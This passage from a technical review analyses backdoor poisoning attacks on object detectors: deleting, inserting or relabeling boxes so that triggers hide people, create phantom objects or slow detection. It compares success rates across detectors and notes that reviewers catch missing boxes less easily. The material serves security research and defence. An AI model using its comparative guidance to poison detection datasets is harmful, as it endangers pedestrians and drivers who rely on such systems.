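With 20% of boxes missing at random, the best confidence is 0.98 with DETR's background weight of 0.1, compared with 0.80 with equal weights. It is 0.99 in the sampling example for Faster R-CNN, where each negative anchor has a 4% chance of selection. Low background weights therefore make a detector tolerant of accidental omissions. If every box with the feature is gone, however, the best confidence is 0 whatever the weight. Low weights also make partial repair more worthwhile for a defender. If reviewers restore a tenth of the deleted T-shirt boxes, the best confidence for the T-shirt rises to 0.53 with DETR's weight, but only to 0.10 with equal weights.

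Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues designed for RetinaNet, departs from the formula in a different way. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p_t)^γ, where p_t is the probability that the network gives to the correct target and γ is usually 2. Examples that the network already gets right then contribute almost nothing to the loss. With 20% of boxes missing at random, the confidence that minimizes this loss, found numerically, is about 0.63 instead of 0.80. Detections still rank in the same order, and the best confidences under feature-linked deletion are still 0 and 1.

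Focal loss changes the strength of the signal much more than it changes the optimum. If a detector reports an unannotated pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and gives a patch of road 0.01, the pedestrian contributes as much loss as about 230 such patches under cross-entropy, and about 1.9 million under focal loss. Lin and colleagues designed focal loss to stop easy background from swamping training, and they note that it does the opposite of a robust loss, which would reduce the influence of outliers. But a visible object without a box is also a hard example, so focal loss emphasizes annotation errors in the same way as useful corrections.

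Hard-negative sampling carries a similar risk. It picks the background regions that the detector gets most wrong, and these are likely to include unannotated objects. If the sampling made unannotated objects count five times as much as annotated ones, omitting 20% of the boxes at random would lower the best confidence to 0.44. Redmon and Farhadi used neither method in YOLOv3. They tried focal loss, but it lowered mAP by about 2 points.

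### Does the excess of negatives help an attacker?

Two papers both start from the large number of negatives but reach opposite conclusions about deleting boxes. In *TransCAB*, the files that people inspect are correct, but the images change when the training program shrinks them. The detector in effect trains on a person in a trigger T-shirt with either no box or a box with the wrong class label. With 20 poisoned images out of 14,041, the attack made the person disappear from YOLOv4's output with an ASR above 80%. Misclassification needed more poisoned images on YOLOv4, and on CenterNet, another one-stage detector, its ASR stayed below 80% even with 0.5% of the images poisoned. However, the two-stage Faster R-CNN learned misclassification from 20 poisoned images, with an ASR of about 93%.

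The researchers attribute this to one-stage detectors training on far more negatives than positives. A person without a box can appear in many negatives, which gives the network many chances to learn not to detect that person, while a person whose box has the wrong class appears only in the scarcer positives. Faster R-CNN samples negatives and positives more evenly, so the mislabeled positives have more influence on its training.

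They did not test this interpretation separately. They also describe YOLO as treating every region with an IoU above 0.5 as positive, which doesn't match Redmon and Farhadi's account of YOLOv3. Chance may also have affected the results. In the disappearance tests, two randomly chosen sets of 20 images produced attack success rates of 59% and 94%.

Dunnett and colleagues argue that the imbalance makes disappearance harder. When a triggered object counts as background, its contribution to training is diluted by that of a vast number of ordinary background predictions. A class change acts on the few positives, so its contribution is diluted less.

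Their measurements on traffic signs, with triggers in fixed positions, support this only for some detectors. On Faster R-CNN, deleting boxes gave an ASR of 4% and changing classes gave 96%. On DINO, a successor of DETR, both gave 94%. Even after the class change, Faster R-CNN had a TDR of 86%, so it had mostly added the false class without dropping the true one. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to matching, because Faster R-CNN trains several overlapping predictions on each object, which spreads the loss among them, while DINO concentrates it on one.

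That account fits the DINO results better than dilution does. In the calculation above, ordinary road doesn't affect the best confidence for a triggered object, although a large number of easy negatives could slow training towards that confidence. The triggers also differed greatly, since a T-shirt covers much of a person and Dunnett's blue square covers only a small part of a sign. Settling the disagreement would take an experiment that varies the weight on background while keeping the detector, the trigger and the poisoned images the same, and neither paper ran one.

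## What happens when an attacker deletes boxes?

Deleting the boxes around people who carry a visible trigger can teach a detector to miss anyone with that trigger. How often this works depends on the detector, the trigger and how successes are counted. Researchers disagree about whether deleting boxes is enough if the attacker doesn't also control training.

### Hiding people in BadDet

Chan and colleagues developed the standard version of this attack. They trained the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector YOLOv3 on COCO and on Pascal VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes. The class to hide was "person", and the trigger was a half-transparent chessboard, 29 pixels on each side. In 20% of the training images, they put the chessboard in the top-left corner of every person's box, then deleted all the person boxes and kept the boxes for other classes. They did not change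 the training procedure, because they assumed the attacker publishes a dataset and has no access to training.

For the test, the trigger was placed on every person. A person counted as vanished if the detector no longer reported them with both confidence and IoU above 0.5.

| Detector and dataset | AP for "person", no triggers | AP for "person", all triggered | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.6% | 27.1% | 67.3% |
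| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 56.8% | 11.2% | 80.0% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 76.8% | 51.0% | 55.3% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.3% | 32.1% | 57.4% |

The mAP over all classes barely reflects the attack's effect. For Faster R-CNN on VOC, it fell from 76.7% without triggers to 74.5% with a trigger on every person.

Every person with the chessboard lacked a box, so by the earlier calculation the optimal confidence for such a person is 0. The detectors' confidence stayed well above that. Chan and colleagues also inserted false boxes, which gave an ASR above 95%. They concluded that a detector learns to recognize a trigger more easily than it learns to let the trigger cancel out a person's features.

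The attack was weaker on a rarer class, "sheep", with an ASR of 37.2% for Faster R-CNN on VOC. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that deletion needs many examples of the target class. But this run poisoned only 1% of the images, so the lower ASR could be due to the rarity of the class, the lower poisoning rate, or both. In practice the two go together, because an attacker can delete only as many sheep boxes as the dataset contains.

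The backdoor also survived when the researchers trained the poisoned COCO models further on clean VOC images. The ASR was still 63.0% for Faster R-CNN and 50.9% for YOLOv3.

### Does the trigger just cover the person?

A patch on a person hides part of that person, so even an unpoisoned detector might miss a few people. To measure this, Chan and colleagues ran the triggered test on detectors they had trained on clean data. The ASR was below 5% in every case, including 4.7% for sheep. Hiding part of the object therefore explains only a small share of the effect.

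The confidence scores support this. People who vanished had an average confidence below 0.22, and over 80% of them scored below 0.15, so most were well under the cutoff of 0.5. Without the trigger, the average for people was above 0.75.

### Boxes of zero size

Luo and colleagues wanted to hide objects of any class. Their trigger was a white patch at the center of an object, with a tenth of the box's width and height, and they poisoned 5% of the training samples. The attack sets a box's width and height to zero but leaves its entry in the file, with the same class and center point, though they describe this as removing the box.

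They tested three detectors on COCO and measured mAP on images in which every object carried the patch:

| Detector | Poisoned model, no patches | Poisoned model, patches | Clean model, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.9% | 10.6% | 35.2% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 39.0% | 7.7% | 35.7% |
| TOOD | 41.1% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

The last column again controls for covering, and the patches alone have little effect. In a test with a phone camera, a printed patch also made the poisoned Sparse R-CNN miss a pair of scissors and a cell phone.

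A zero-size entry differs from a missing one because the file still lists an object with a class and a position. Its effect on training depends on the matching rules described earlier. In FCOS, no grid point lies inside a box without area, so the object's points become negatives, as they would after a deletion. DETR-family detectors pair every annotated object with a prediction, so one prediction gets the right class and a target size of zero. In Faster R-CNN, every anchor has an IoU of zero with such a box, so none can pass the 0.7 threshold, and the outcome depends on how the program handles a tie among all the anchors.

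Dunnett and colleagues often found duplicate detections of one object and phantom boxes beside the real ones in the output of detectors poisoned this way. They consider the zero dimensions the likely cause. This is plausible, since an entry with zero dimensions can still teach a detector that an object is present while giving a useless size for that object.

Such extra boxes can lower mAP sharply. Suppose a detector still finds 70% of the triggered people but also reports nine phantom boxes for each person it finds, with similar confidence. Its precision is about 0.1 and its AP about 0.07, close to the 0 it would score if it missed everyone.

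Dunnett and colleagues saw this pattern in their models. With zero-size boxes, FCOS had an mAP of only 4.9% on triggered images, but its ASR was 29%, so it still found 71% of the triggered objects. Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 3.8% and an ASR of 44%. The two measures agreed only on DINO, which had an mAP of 0.2% and an ASR of 98%. The low mAP that Luo and colleagues reported is therefore weak evidence that objects disappeared.

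### One triggered object at a time

Earlier tests put triggers on many objects in the same image, so a neighbor's trigger could have helped hide an object. In a re-test published in January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues made a separate test image for each eligible object and put the trigger on that object alone. They counted the attack as successful if the detector no longer reported the object's true class at an IoU of 0.5. They tested both the original zero-size boxes and a version with the box entries removed.

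They used COCO and the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street images with annotated signs. On the signs, the blue square that served as the trigger sat high, low or in both places, and in further runs at a random position. On COCO it was always in the center, because the objects are too crowded for random placement. They also tested the sign detectors on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger. The table gives the ASR:

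| Detector | COCO, zero-size boxes | COCO, removed boxes | Signs, removed boxes, fixed positions | Signs, removed boxes, random positions | Photographed signs, removed boxes, fixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 28.7% | 35.1% | 59.0% | 27.5% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.4% | 39.7% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 97.9% | 97.4% | 94.4% | 87.2% | 70.3% |
| YOLOv5 | not tested | not tested | 65.1% | 17.3% | 35.5% |

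On COCO, removing the entries gave about the same ASR as setting them to zero, but it did far less damage to Faster R-CNN's accuracy on clean images. mAP fell from 37.0% to 36.6% with removed boxes and to 20.4% with zero-size ones. On the signs, the choice mattered most for DINO. Zero-size boxes gave an ASR of 28.0% at fixed positions and 8.1% at random ones, far below the results for removed boxes. This is hard to reconcile with the COCO results, where both versions worked equally well on DINO.

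The re-test may not have matched the original attack. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attack lowered clean mAP on Faster R-CNN by only half a point, compared with almost 17 points in the re-test. Dunnett and colleagues also give the original poison rate as 25%, while Luo and colleagues state 5%.

Placing the trigger at random positions more than halved the ASR on FCOS and cut it by almost three quarters on YOLOv5. Chan and colleagues had found almost no difference. Their ASR was 67.8% with the chessboard at random positions inside the box, in both training and testing, and 67.3% with it in the corner.

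Trigger size may explain the difference. On a person 100 pixels wide and 290 tall, Chan's chessboard covers 2.9% of the box, Luo's patch 1% and Dunnett's square about 0.3%. Chan and colleagues found that larger triggers hide people better. A small square is probably also harder for the detector to learn when its position keeps changing.

### Why not just delete more boxes?

Dunnett and colleagues also raised the poison rate until every eligible object carried a trigger and had no usable box. ASR rose modestly, but clean mAP fell substantially. Luo and colleagues had reported the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

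The earlier calculation suggests why. If a detector can't distinguish triggered objects from untriggered ones, the deletions act like random omissions. Deleting half of the eligible boxes then lowers the best confidence for all such objects to 0.5, if positives and negatives count equally. At a rate of 100%, no eligible object in the training set has a normal box, so the detector has no examples from which to learn that it should report large objects without a trigger. Extra poison therefore eventually removes the contrast between triggered and untriggered objects on which the backdoor depends.

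From these results, Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks are "consistently unreliable" unless the attacker can influence training. Their own attack adds a penalty to the loss that grows when a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and still gives the object's true class high confidence. With this penalty, the ASR was about 97% or higher on COCO for all three detectors, between 84% and 98% on the traffic signs, and between 60% and 85% on the photographed signs.

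### Transformers are an exception

The conclusion is broader than the researchers' own results support. DINO, a transformer-based detector, missed 97.4% of triggered objects on COCO and 94.4% of triggered signs when the attacker only added triggers and removed boxes. Clean mAP on COCO fell from 50.4% to 38.0%, a drop that a buyer who knew DINO's usual accuracy would notice. On the signs, clean mAP fell only from 59.3% to 56.3%.

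The one-to-one matching described earlier may help explain DINO's results. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Dunnett and colleagues put YOLO in the same group, and YOLOv5 lost only 17% of the signs when the trigger position was random.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained the transformer detector DETR on COCO with the ordinary detection loss and poisoned 70% of the images. A 50-pixel patch that was always in the top-left corner gave an ASR of 97% to nearly 100%, depending on whether the aim was to hide one class or everything. When they moved the same patch across a grid of positions covering the whole image, the ASR averaged only 10% to 16%. They then trained with pictures of a mug as the trigger, varying its position, size and viewing angle, and the average rose to between 91% and 99%. Clean mAP stayed within about a point of the unpoisoned model's.

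This shows that a transformer can learn disappearance without a special penalty, and that a high ASR at one position is little evidence of a high ASR at others. It is weaker evidence about tampered datasets, because Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training. Their program splits the data and generates new poisoned images in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the same photograph can appear clean in one epoch and poisoned in the next. That could not happen in a dataset with 70% of its images permanently altered.

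### People are easier to hide than everything

Two other groups tried only to hide people, and got much better results on one-stage detectors. In *Dangerous Cloak*, which appeared a few months before BadDet, Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear as the trigger. They photographed volunteers, drew boxes around everyone except the person in that shirt, and added about 500 of these pictures to VOC, so that they made up about 3% of the training data.

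Over 16 test videos, the attack success rate averaged 98% to 99% on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, and mAP on ordinary images did not drop. Reaching that rate took 50 extra pictures in poor light or at long distance; without them, YOLOv3 averaged 86%. The detectors still found people wearing the same shirt in other colors, and they found the wearer of the blue shirt again when that person turned away from the camera. They had evidently learned the combination of the color and the bear.

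The attack mostly failed against Faster R-CNN, with an average ASR of 14% and an ASR below 12% in all but two of the videos. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the random sampling of negatives, which seldom selects the region around the person without a box. Their explanation agrees with the earlier sampling example. When the researchers forced those regions into the negatives and added a term to the loss, the ASR rose to 94%. For this detector, their results support the conclusion that Dunnett and colleagues reached four years later.

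But Zeng and colleagues did hide people from Faster R-CNN when they repeated the BadDet attack in 2026 to get poisoned models for testing a defense. With 10% to 30% of the images poisoned, the ASR was 69.3% on VOC and 81.7% on COCO, each about 2 points above the original result. On YOLOv5, the ASR was 96.5% and 99.9%. With a Poké Ball sticker as the trigger, it was similar on YOLOv5 and somewhat lower on Faster R-CNN (57.7% and 76.1%).

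Deletion alone has produced ASRs from 4% to 82% on Faster R-CNN. The number of poisoned images probably explains part of this range, since poisoning more images gives the sampler more chances to pick a triggered person. It can't explain all of it, because the sheep attack reached 37% with 1% of the images poisoned, while the T-shirt attack reached only 14% with 3%. The attacks also differed in trigger size, the number of classes to hide and implementation details.

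Dunnett and colleagues did not run the person-only version of BadDet. They tested attacks on every class at once, with a much smaller trigger, and inferred from those that deletion fails. It remains untested whether Faster R-CNN would still miss most people if only one person at a time carried the chessboard.

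## What happens when an attacker inserts boxes?

If a false box always accompanies the same pattern in training, a detector learns to report the pattern as an object. It may then report a pedestrian on an empty road wherever the pattern appears. In most experiments, this has worked more reliably than hiding a real person from the detector. However, the attacker has to add false boxes to the training set, where a reviewer can see them.

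### A small pattern that becomes a person

Chan and colleagues put a half-transparent chessboard of 9 by 9 pixels at a random place in 10% of the training images. They added one "person" box, 30 pixels wide and 60 tall, centered on the chessboard, and left all the real boxes unchanged. If the chessboard's top-left corner is at (400, 300), its center is at (404.5, 304.5), and the false box runs from (389.5, 274.5) to (419.5, 334.5).

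Training treats this box like any other, so the predictions matched to it become positive samples with the class "person". The box's edges are always 15 pixels to the left and right of the chessboard's center and 30 pixels above and below it. The detector can therefore learn to place a box of fixed size around the pattern, and doesn't need to locate the edges of a body.

Every test image had a trigger. An attack succeeded if the detector reported a person there with both confidence and IoU above 0.5, which rules out a box more than 10 pixels off to the side.

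| Detector and dataset | AP for "person", no triggers | AP for "person", triggers added | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 76.1% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 58.4% | 70.8% | 95.4% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 83.4% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 75.6% | 81.2% | 95.8% |

False boxes count as correct answers in the AP with triggers. This AP is higher than the AP without triggers because the detectors found the chessboard more easily than they found real people. Their average confidence in the chessboard detections was above 0.95, close to the optimum of 1 calculated earlier for a pattern that always has a box.

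Insertion also worked for a rare class. With "sheep" as the false class, the ASR was 98.7%, compared with 37.2% for deletion. Unlike deletion, insertion isn't limited by the number of sheep in the dataset. Further training on clean VOC images barely weakened the backdoor, which still had an ASR of 93.8% for Faster R-CNN and 92.1% for YOLOv3.

Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, the documentation for a package that tests such attacks, defines the ASR as the share of false boxes that the model predicts. The package's default confidence cutoff is 0.05, so it can count detections that Chan's rule would reject.

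### Is insertion always easier than deletion?

Chan and colleagues' explanation is that a detector learns a new pattern more easily than it learns to let the pattern cancel a person's features.

Faster R-CNN's sampling may be another reason. It favors anchors that match a false box over anchors around a person whose box is missing, so inserting a box would produce a stronger training signal than removing one, even if both errors were equally hard to learn.

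Zeng and colleagues ran both attacks on two detectors, with three triggers. They poisoned 10% of the images for insertion and 20% for deletion. The table gives the ASR:

| Trigger and dataset | YOLOv5, insertion | YOLOv5, deletion | Faster R-CNN, insertion | Faster R-CNN, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, VOC | 65.1% | 96.5% | 98.4% | 69.3% |
| Chessboard, COCO | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 81.7% |
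| White patch, VOC | 73.7% | 71.1% | 92.7% | 49.9% |
| White patch, COCO | 88.2% | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Poké Ball, VOC | 96.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 57.7% |
| Poké Ball, COCO | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 76.1% |

On Faster R-CNN, insertion was more effective than deletion in every comparison, by 6 to 43 points. On YOLOv5, the two attacks were within 3 points of each other in four of the six comparisons, and deletion was clearly more effective in the other two. This fits the sampling explanation better than the idea that a person's features are hard to override, but neither explains all the results. The deletion runs also had twice as many poisoned images, and in Chan's experiments insertion led by about 40 points on YOLOv3, even though YOLOv3 doesn't sample negatives at random.

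The transformer detector DETR learned both attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained it with a patch in the top-left corner, single-class insertion reached an ASR of 100% in that corner but averaged 27% across the image. Training with pictures of a mug in varied positions raised that average to 99.6%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Making the mug produce objects of random classes reduced clean accuracy more, lowering mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 72.2% to 64.4%. Dunnett and colleagues left insertion out of their re-test, including their checks with physical triggers, but they note that Cheng and colleagues produced false objects by editing only the images and leaving every box correct.

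A false object may be easier to remove when the detector is in use. Zeng's defense makes 45 corrupted copies of each incoming image, repairs them with an image-generation model and keeps only the detections that recur. With the chessboard trigger, it cut the ASR to 0% for insertion and to between 19% and 28% for deletion. However, the insertion trigger was only about half as wide as the deletion trigger, so it was probably easier to destroy. With white patches of equal size, 37% to 57% of insertions and 24% to 56% of deletions still succeeded. The defense also takes about 15 seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car.

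### Flooding a detector with candidates

Inserted boxes can also slow a detector down. *Event Burst Trigger* attacks SpikeYOLO, a detector for event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole pictures. The researchers poisoned between 5% and 20% of the samples in a set of city driving recordings, adding to each a trigger and a dense cluster of overlapping false boxes in the background, usually 8 by 8 pixels each. The paper gives the density as a setting of 0.5 or 1 and doesn't report the number of boxes per frame.

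Two triggers, both at full density, show the range of results. One is a small patch of events, and the other is noise spread over the whole frame.

| Training data | Candidates before suppression | Time for suppression | Total time per frame | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | not reported | 0.165 ms | 42.6 ms | 66.6% |
| Patch, 10% of samples | 5,695 | 2.2 ms | 45.1 ms | 64.6% |
| Noise, 10% of samples | 7,029 | 2.9 ms | 44.1 ms | 58.0% |
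| Noise, 20% of samples | 10,495 | 6.7 ms | 49.5 ms | 56.7% |

Non-maximum suppression compares candidates in pairs, so in the worst case the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. The strongest noise attack produced 1.8 times as many candidates as the patch, and suppression took 3 times as long.

The paper's main result is that suppression became up to 38 times slower. Suppression took only 0.4% of the clean model's time, so the whole detector slowed much less, from about 23 frames per second to 20. Total time rises by 16% in the table, but the paper gives 22%, which implies a somewhat faster clean run as the baseline. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the attack raised minimum processor use from 53% to 75%, which leaves less capacity for other tasks.

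The strongest version lowered mAP by almost 10 points, which anyone who knew the detector's normal score would notice, although the paper describes accuracy as largely preserved. The patch lowered mAP by only 2 points and still made non-maximum suppression more than 13 times slower.

To flood the detector, an attacker must choose the right size for the false boxes as well as add many of them. SpikeYOLO uses separate grids for objects of different sizes, and boxes of 8, 20 or 40 pixels each suited one of the grids. All three sizes made suppression about 16 times slower, but mAP fell to 58.0%, 49.2% and 29.4% respectively. Boxes of 2 or 160 pixels suited none of the grids and made suppression only about three times slower.

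The researchers also conclude that the density of false boxes affects speed more directly than the share of poisoned samples does, but their results are mixed. With noise as the trigger, poisoning 5% of samples at full density produced more candidates than poisoning 10% at half density (6,519 against 5,417). However, poisoning 10% at full density produced fewer than poisoning 20% at half density (7,029 against 7,565).

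An attacker can cause this kind of overload without access to the training set. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an earlier poisoning attack with the same aim, but also an attack that only alters input images. The second attack raises the number of candidates in a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000. DETR doesn't have this weakness because it makes a fixed number of predictions and has no suppression step. Other detectors could cap the number of candidates, though this might reduce their accuracy.

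### False boxes without a trigger

Without a trigger, the main danger from false boxes is a loss of precision. Suppose a detector reports 100 pedestrians and 80 of them are real, so its precision is 0.8. If false boxes in the training set lead it to report 60 more pedestrians who don't exist, its precision falls to 80/160, or 0.5, while its recall stays the same. AP falls only if some of the new false reports have higher confidence scores than correct ones.

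False boxes scattered over empty road, as explained earlier, have little effect on confidence. Boxes around one kind of object are more dangerous. Suppose a fraction f of all litter bins in the training images have a false "pedestrian" box, and a negative counts w times as much as a positive. The same reasoning as for missing boxes gives the best confidence for a litter bin:

p = f / (f + w(1 − f))

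If 5% of the bins have a false box, the best confidence is 0.05 with equal weights and 0.34 with DETR's background weight of 0.1. With the 4% selection rate from the Faster R-CNN example, it is 0.57 in the proposal stage, though the second stage could still reject the bin. Low background weights therefore make a detector sensitive to false boxes, even though they protect it against missing ones. Studies of annotation noise usually place spurious boxes at random, which is milder than this attack.

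### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer can judge an inserted box by looking at it. *We don't need no bounding-boxes* (2016) made this a simple task in which annotators see one box with a class name and answer yes or no. If a box has been deleted, the reviewer has no box to judge and must search the whole image for the unlabeled object.

*Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection* (2020) makes the same distinction in the work of correcting a model's boxes. The number of boxes to remove is the number of detections times (1 − precision), and the number to add is the number of real objects times (1 − recall). If a model draws 900 boxes around 1,000 objects and 810 of the boxes are right, a reviewer has to remove 90 and add 190. The reviewer can find the 90 by checking the 900 boxes, but has no such list to check for the 190 missing ones.

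For this reason, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues consider missing boxes the hardest annotation errors to find (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025). They had crowd workers re-annotate people in KITTI driving images. Checking whether a box contained a pedestrian took about 3.4 seconds per answer, or 38 seconds for eleven answers. Searching the images for people was slower and less complete. Two separate searches, each by three annotators, produced 2,833 and 2,099 boxes. The merged set had 3,078, so even the better search missed about 8% of them.

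A spot check would very likely catch Chan's insertion attack. The attack puts a "person" box with no person in it in one image out of ten, so a random sample of 50 images would contain five such images on average, and at least one with a probability of 99.5%. The researchers found that the chessboard still works at 10% opacity, when it is almost invisible, but an attacker can't make the false box harder to see in the same way.

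A visible box may still go unchecked. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people reviewed boxes that a model had drawn on driving images. Without guidance, they mostly adjusted boxes that were already accurate and left the doubtful ones alone. When colored borders marked the boxes whose edges the model was unsure of, participants corrected those more often. The experiment concerned badly placed edges, and a box around nothing may be easier to spot.

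Reviewers can also be too lenient. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) cites experiments in which crowd workers accepted boxes with an IoU below 0.5. That would help an attacker whose false boxes partly cover real objects. *AnywhereDoor* (2025), for example, copies every real box in a poisoned image and shifts and resizes the copies at random. A reviewer might well accept a copy shown alone, but would notice that every object had two boxes if all the boxes were shown together.

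Published datasets offer indirect evidence that missing boxes escape review more often than false ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-annotated KITTI and the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348, so the original had far more missing boxes than spurious ones. Some of the increase comes from regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. Annotators may also overlook more objects than they invent, in which case the imbalance would be weak evidence about reviewers. Measuring catch rates directly would require planting equal numbers of false boxes and deletions in a review queue and counting how many of each the reviewers find. None of these studies did that, so the claim that deletions escape review more often than insertions is well argued but has not been measured.

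## What happens when a box stays but its class or size is changed?

An attacker can poison a dataset without removing any boxes, by changing class names or shrinking boxes. Wrong class names can train a detector to misname any object that carries the trigger, though the detector often reports the correct name too. Some driver-assistance software estimates a car's distance from its box's height, so a box that is too small can make the car seem farther away than it is.

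### One trigger per object, or one for the whole image

Chan and colleagues tested two class-change attacks, each with "person" as the false class and 30% of the training images poisoned. In the regional attack, they put a 29-pixel chessboard in the top-left corner of every object that wasn't a person and changed that object's class to "person". In the global attack, they put a 49-pixel chessboard in the top-left corner of the image and changed the class of every object in it to "person". Neither attack changed the box coordinates.

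The attack succeeded on an object if the detector reported a person there with both confidence and IoU above 0.5. The table gives the ASR:

| Detector and dataset | Regional attack | Global attack |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 88.2% | 61.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.8% | 47.4% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 59.4% | 48.5% |

The tie for YOLOv3 on VOC may be a misprint, because the paper's text says that the global attack had the lower ASR on every detector and dataset. In this case, AP measured against the attacker's labels was 70.5% for the regional attack and 53.0% for the global one.

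Chan and colleagues think the global attack is harder because the trigger and the object may be in different places. In the regional attack, an object's box contains both the object and the chessboard, so the detector can learn the connection from the box alone. In the global attack, the network has to carry information from the corner of the image to an object that may be hundreds of pixels away. The second stage of Faster R-CNN classifies each object from the features of its own region, which may contain little information from the corner.

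Transformer detectors combine information from the whole image, so the global attack should be easier for them to learn. Liu and colleagues got an ASR of 85.2% when they ran it on DETR with a 50-pixel patch in the corner and 30% of COCO's images poisoned. This fits the explanation, although their attacker also controls training. When they moved the patch to other parts of the image, the average ASR fell to about 4%. Training with pictures of a mug in varied positions raised the average to 83%.

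The size of the trigger mattered too. In a preliminary test, Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel patch, then changed the patch's size without moving it. The ASR was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. A printed trigger seen from far away could therefore fail unless the attacker had trained the detector on several sizes.

Both of Chan's attacks did worse on COCO than on VOC. The researchers attribute the regional attack's lower attack success rate on COCO to the dataset's many small objects, which the detector fails to find. When the regional attack changed an object's class, the detector's average confidence in "person" was above 0.86.

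As with insertion, the false class can be a rare one. When it was "sheep" instead of "person", the regional attack had an ASR of 85.2% against Faster R-CNN on VOC, and the global attack had an ASR of 69.4%.

Both attacks leave errors that are obvious to a reviewer. In three images out of ten, the cars, sofas and dogs are all labeled "person". A random sample of ten images has a 97% chance of including at least one such image.

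### Two names for one object

The ASR counts an attack as a success even if the detector also reports the object under its true class. Such duplicates can survive because non-maximum suppression usually runs separately for each class, so a "person" box doesn't remove a "car" box in the same place. FCOS and DINO also score each class independently, so a single predicted box can have high scores for two classes.

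Dunnett and colleagues repeated the regional attack on COCO with one triggered object at a time and measured how many objects kept their true class (the TDR):

| Detector | ASR | TDR | Objects reported under both classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 44.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. FCOS gives 99.5% of the objects the false name and 75.9% the true one, so at least 75.4% have both. The attack therefore replaced the true name for at most 24% of objects on FCOS, 55% on Faster R-CNN and 42% on DINO.

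The effect of a changed class depends on the system that uses the detections. Suppose a detector reports a triggered cyclist as a car with a confidence of 0.95 and as a cyclist with a confidence of 0.70. A braking system that reacts to any cyclist detection above 0.5 will still brake, but a system that keeps only the most confident class at each location will discard the cyclist detection.

Some attacks succeed as long as the detector reports the false class. Chan and colleagues give the example of a security system that mistakes a malicious car for a person authorized to enter. If the gate opens whenever the detector reports an authorized person, it will open even if the detector also reports a car. The ASR is the relevant measure for this kind of attack, while the TDR matters when the attacker needs the detector not to report the true class.

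On traffic signs, the attack replaced the class much more thoroughly on some detectors. The table gives Dunnett's results for triggers in fixed positions, on ordinary test images with a digital trigger and on photographs of signs with a physical one:

| Detector | ASR, digital trigger | TDR, digital trigger | ASR, physical trigger | TDR, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3% | 34.5% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
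| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 85.7% | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 22.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 3.1% | 82.1% | 21.8% |

DINO and YOLOv5 mostly dropped the true class, even though the attacker had changed only the training data. The researchers point to the loss functions, as well as the matching of predictions to objects discussed earlier. YOLOv5's binary cross-entropy strongly penalizes any remaining score for the old class, while focal loss gives little weight to predictions that are already nearly right.

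DINO dropped the true class more readily than Faster R-CNN on the signs, but on COCO it kept the true class more often, in 58% of cases against Faster R-CNN's 45%. Matching alone can't explain both results, because it should make DINO drop the true class more readily on any dataset.

Results from Zeng and colleagues also suggest that Faster R-CNN retains true classes, although they did not measure the TDR. Their class-change attack on VOC had an ASR of 94.6% on Faster R-CNN and 87.7% on YOLOv5. On triggered images, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 44.9% and YOLOv5 had 8.2%. Faster R-CNN could hardly have scored that high if it had stopped predicting the true classes. The mAP gap was much smaller on COCO, with 6.3% for Faster R-CNN and 0.4% for YOLOv5.

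Raising the poison rate makes only some detectors reliably drop the true class. Dunnett and colleagues found that DINO and YOLOv5 did so once the rate exceeded 50%, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced duplicates at 100%. An attacker who controls training can add the paper's penalty to the loss, which cut the TDR on COCO to 3.2% or less for all three detectors. On YOLOv5, however, the penalty raised the TDR on signs from 3.1% to 7.5%.

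### Boxes in the wrong place

*ShrinkBox* describes its attack as the first backdoor aimed specifically at a box's dimensions. Backdoors that affect a box's position are older. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*, a collection of clean and backdoored detectors for testing defenses, includes triggers that shift a box in a chosen direction by the box's own size. A box moved that far no longer overlaps the object, so anyone who compared it with the image would see the error.

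*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses the overlap of two ordinary objects as the trigger. In one example, a person stands in front of a sheep, and the detector reports the sheep too far to the right. Across four versions of YOLO, this attack had a success rate of 78.5% to 83.1% on COCO and 92.8% to 94.8% on VOC.

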